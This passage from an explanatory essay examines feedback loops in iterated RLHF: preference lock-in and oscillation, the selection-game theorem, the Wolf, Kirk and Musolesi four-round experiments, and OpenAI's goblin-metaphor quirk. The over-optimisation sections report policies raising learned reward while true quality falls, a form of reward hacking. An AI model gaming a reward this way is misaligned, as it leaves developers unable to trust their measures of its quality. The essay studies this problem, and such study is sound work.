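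With a partly fixed reference, the outcome depends on the reference's initial preference rather than the policy's. Suppose $a = 0.5$ and the fixed reference has odds of 100 to 1 against the careful run. The log-odds then settle at $-4.6 + 0.8 = -3.8$ from any start, so the policy wipes carefully only 2% of the time. Chen and colleagues prove that such convergence occurs whenever updates are sufficiently weak, but the policy can still converge to a preference inherited from its reference.

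Stronger updates and heavier reliance on the current policy lead to other failures. If people's preferences form a consistent ranking and satisfy a further condition on their strength, a policy that always serves as its own reference eventually puts all its probability on the best output. That is a loss of variety, but the wrong answer doesn't win. If the preferences form a cycle, like rock, paper and scissors, the policy can oscillate indefinitely. Let $m$ be how far each winning probability exceeds one half and $s$ the share of comparisons drawn from the current policy. In the symmetric three-way case, balance is unstable if

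$$a^2 + \frac{m^2 b^2 s^2}{3} > 1$$

With $a = 0.9$, $m = 0.4$ and all comparisons drawn from the current policy, this happens once $b$ exceeds about 1.9.

Chen and colleagues simulated the update formula on 118 cyclic and 4,924 consistently ordered sets of preferences over four answers, derived from human ratings. They did not train a language model between rounds. Oscillation and concentration both increased with the parameters, as predicted. Some of the cycles came from how the researchers built the data, because each comparison used a randomly chosen aspect of quality.

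In Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues' *The Alignment Game* (2026), a model's owner and its public take turns selecting the outputs used to train the next version. Selection multiplies each output's probability by a factor that depends on how its reward compares with those of other outputs. Outputs with equal rewards get equal factors, so the ratio between their probabilities never changes. For example, a policy that starts with 70% hurried and 30% careful runs keeps those proportions if both parties value hurried and careful runs equally. If both parties have the same single favourite output, it eventually replaces all others, provided the starting distribution includes it.

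In this model, the starting point matters when several outputs are tied for best. A teacher who presents two demonstrations as good without ranking them creates such a tie. With exact selection, the initial imbalance between the tied outputs persists without growing, although finite samples would probably make it drift.

Falahati and colleagues also prove that if the two parties have different sets of favourites, no process of this kind can simultaneously preserve the favourites unique to each party, give both parties equal influence and produce a result that doesn't depend on its starting distribution. The theorem assumes fixed rewards, so it covers dependence on the starting policy but not feedback from the policy to the reward model.

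### Fresh labels over four rounds

Fresh human labels on the policy's latest behaviour should make a reward model harder to exploit. Over-optimisation occurs when a policy keeps raising its learned reward while its true quality stops improving or falls. This can happen even when the reward model ranks almost every pair correctly, as in Tien and colleagues' robot tasks. But an initial preference can stay locked in even when the policy never exploits the reward model.

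*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) measured over-optimisation across four rounds. The policy was a language model with 410 million parameters, and most of the reward models had 70 million. In each round, the latest policy gave two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and a reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled the pairs in place of human judges. A new reward model was trained on these labels, and the policy was then trained on that reward model's scores for 6,000 steps. Most settings were run eight times with different random seeds.

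They varied what each round inherited from earlier ones.

| Component | Options tested |
|---|---|
| Comparisons | Only the latest set, all sets together, or a sample from every set with the total size held constant |
| Reward | The latest model's score, the average or lowest score from all models so far, or one model with averaged weights |
| Policy at the start of a round | The original policy, the latest one, or a mixture of an earlier starting point and the latest policy |

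In the first round, the true score fell below zero once the policy had moved far from its original behaviour. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original one kept a positive true score at that distance, however Wolf and colleagues combined the comparisons. Training on all the comparisons worked best. The gap between learned and true scores shrank from round to round, but most methods improved little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained.

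Part of the advantage of keeping every comparison must come from having more data, since the fourth reward model then had four times as much as the first. But using only the latest 1,000 comparisons, the same number as in the first round, also improved greatly on that round. This is better evidence that fresh labels help, although that setting had only four runs.

Combining reward models made little difference at the smaller size. With reward models of 160 million parameters, taking their average or lowest score gave results close to those from training on all comparisons.

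The policy's starting point in each round mattered more. Policies that restarted from the original policy each round improved steadily, while those that continued from the latest one over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered. Their average true score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Mixing old and new policies improved results on average, but the runs that had over-optimised most did not recover. Early over-optimisation therefore persisted in the policy even though the reward model was improving.

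The design can't show whether such mistakes also persist in the reward model. Wolf and colleagues started every reward model from the same pretrained network with a new random output layer, so random preferences from one output layer could not pass directly to the next round. Preferences from the shared pretrained network could reappear in each round, as in Christian and colleagues' experiments, but average scores would not reveal them. A test of lock-in would keep the reward model's weights between rounds and track which item it prefers in each of a fixed set of pairs.

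Wolf and colleagues also discuss what it would mean for the rounds to converge. A reward model is performatively stable if training a policy on it and then retraining it on that policy's outputs gives the same model again. They point out that the standard proof of convergence doesn't apply, because a small change in the reward can produce a very different policy. A stable model could also be wrong, for instance if the arm always leaves the corner dirty and so never produces a run that would correct the model.

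### A quirk in deployed models

Developers' accounts of deployed systems provide weaker evidence, because nobody ran these systems as experiments. The closest published case is ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* cites OpenAI figures showing that mentions of "goblin" rose 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced the habit to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, in which a reward signal meant to identify good answers accidentally favoured metaphors about creatures.

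This personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so goblins were about 78 times as frequent in its responses as in the others. The habit also spread to other modes through a feedback loop. Rewarded answers contained the metaphors, so the model produced them more often, and some of its outputs then became examples for further training.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that the company then retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause. That model never offered the personality, but goblins and gremlins were more common in its answers than in GPT-5.4's.

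That increase is consistent with a quirk persisting in recycled training data after its original source is gone. But GPT-5.5 presumably differed from GPT-5.4 in other ways too, and there was no otherwise identical model trained without the recycled outputs to compare it with. The earlier fall in mentions is no better as a test, because if the personality produced two thirds of them, retiring it would have caused a large drop even with no change to the underlying model.

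The case also differs from the reward-model loop. In the published explanation, a reward signal favoured creature metaphors and the policy learned from its own outputs. The explanation doesn't trace the preference to a reward model's random starting weights or report that retraining a reward model made the preference stronger. OpenAI removed the signal and filtered the data at the same time, so it's impossible to tell from later improvements which change mattered more.

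To isolate how a reward model's faults spread through recycled outputs, a developer could train two otherwise identical models with the same faulty reward and recycle outputs in only one of them. To test for lock-in, the developer would also need to train several reward models from different starting weights and track them through every round. No developer appears to have published either experiment for a deployed system.
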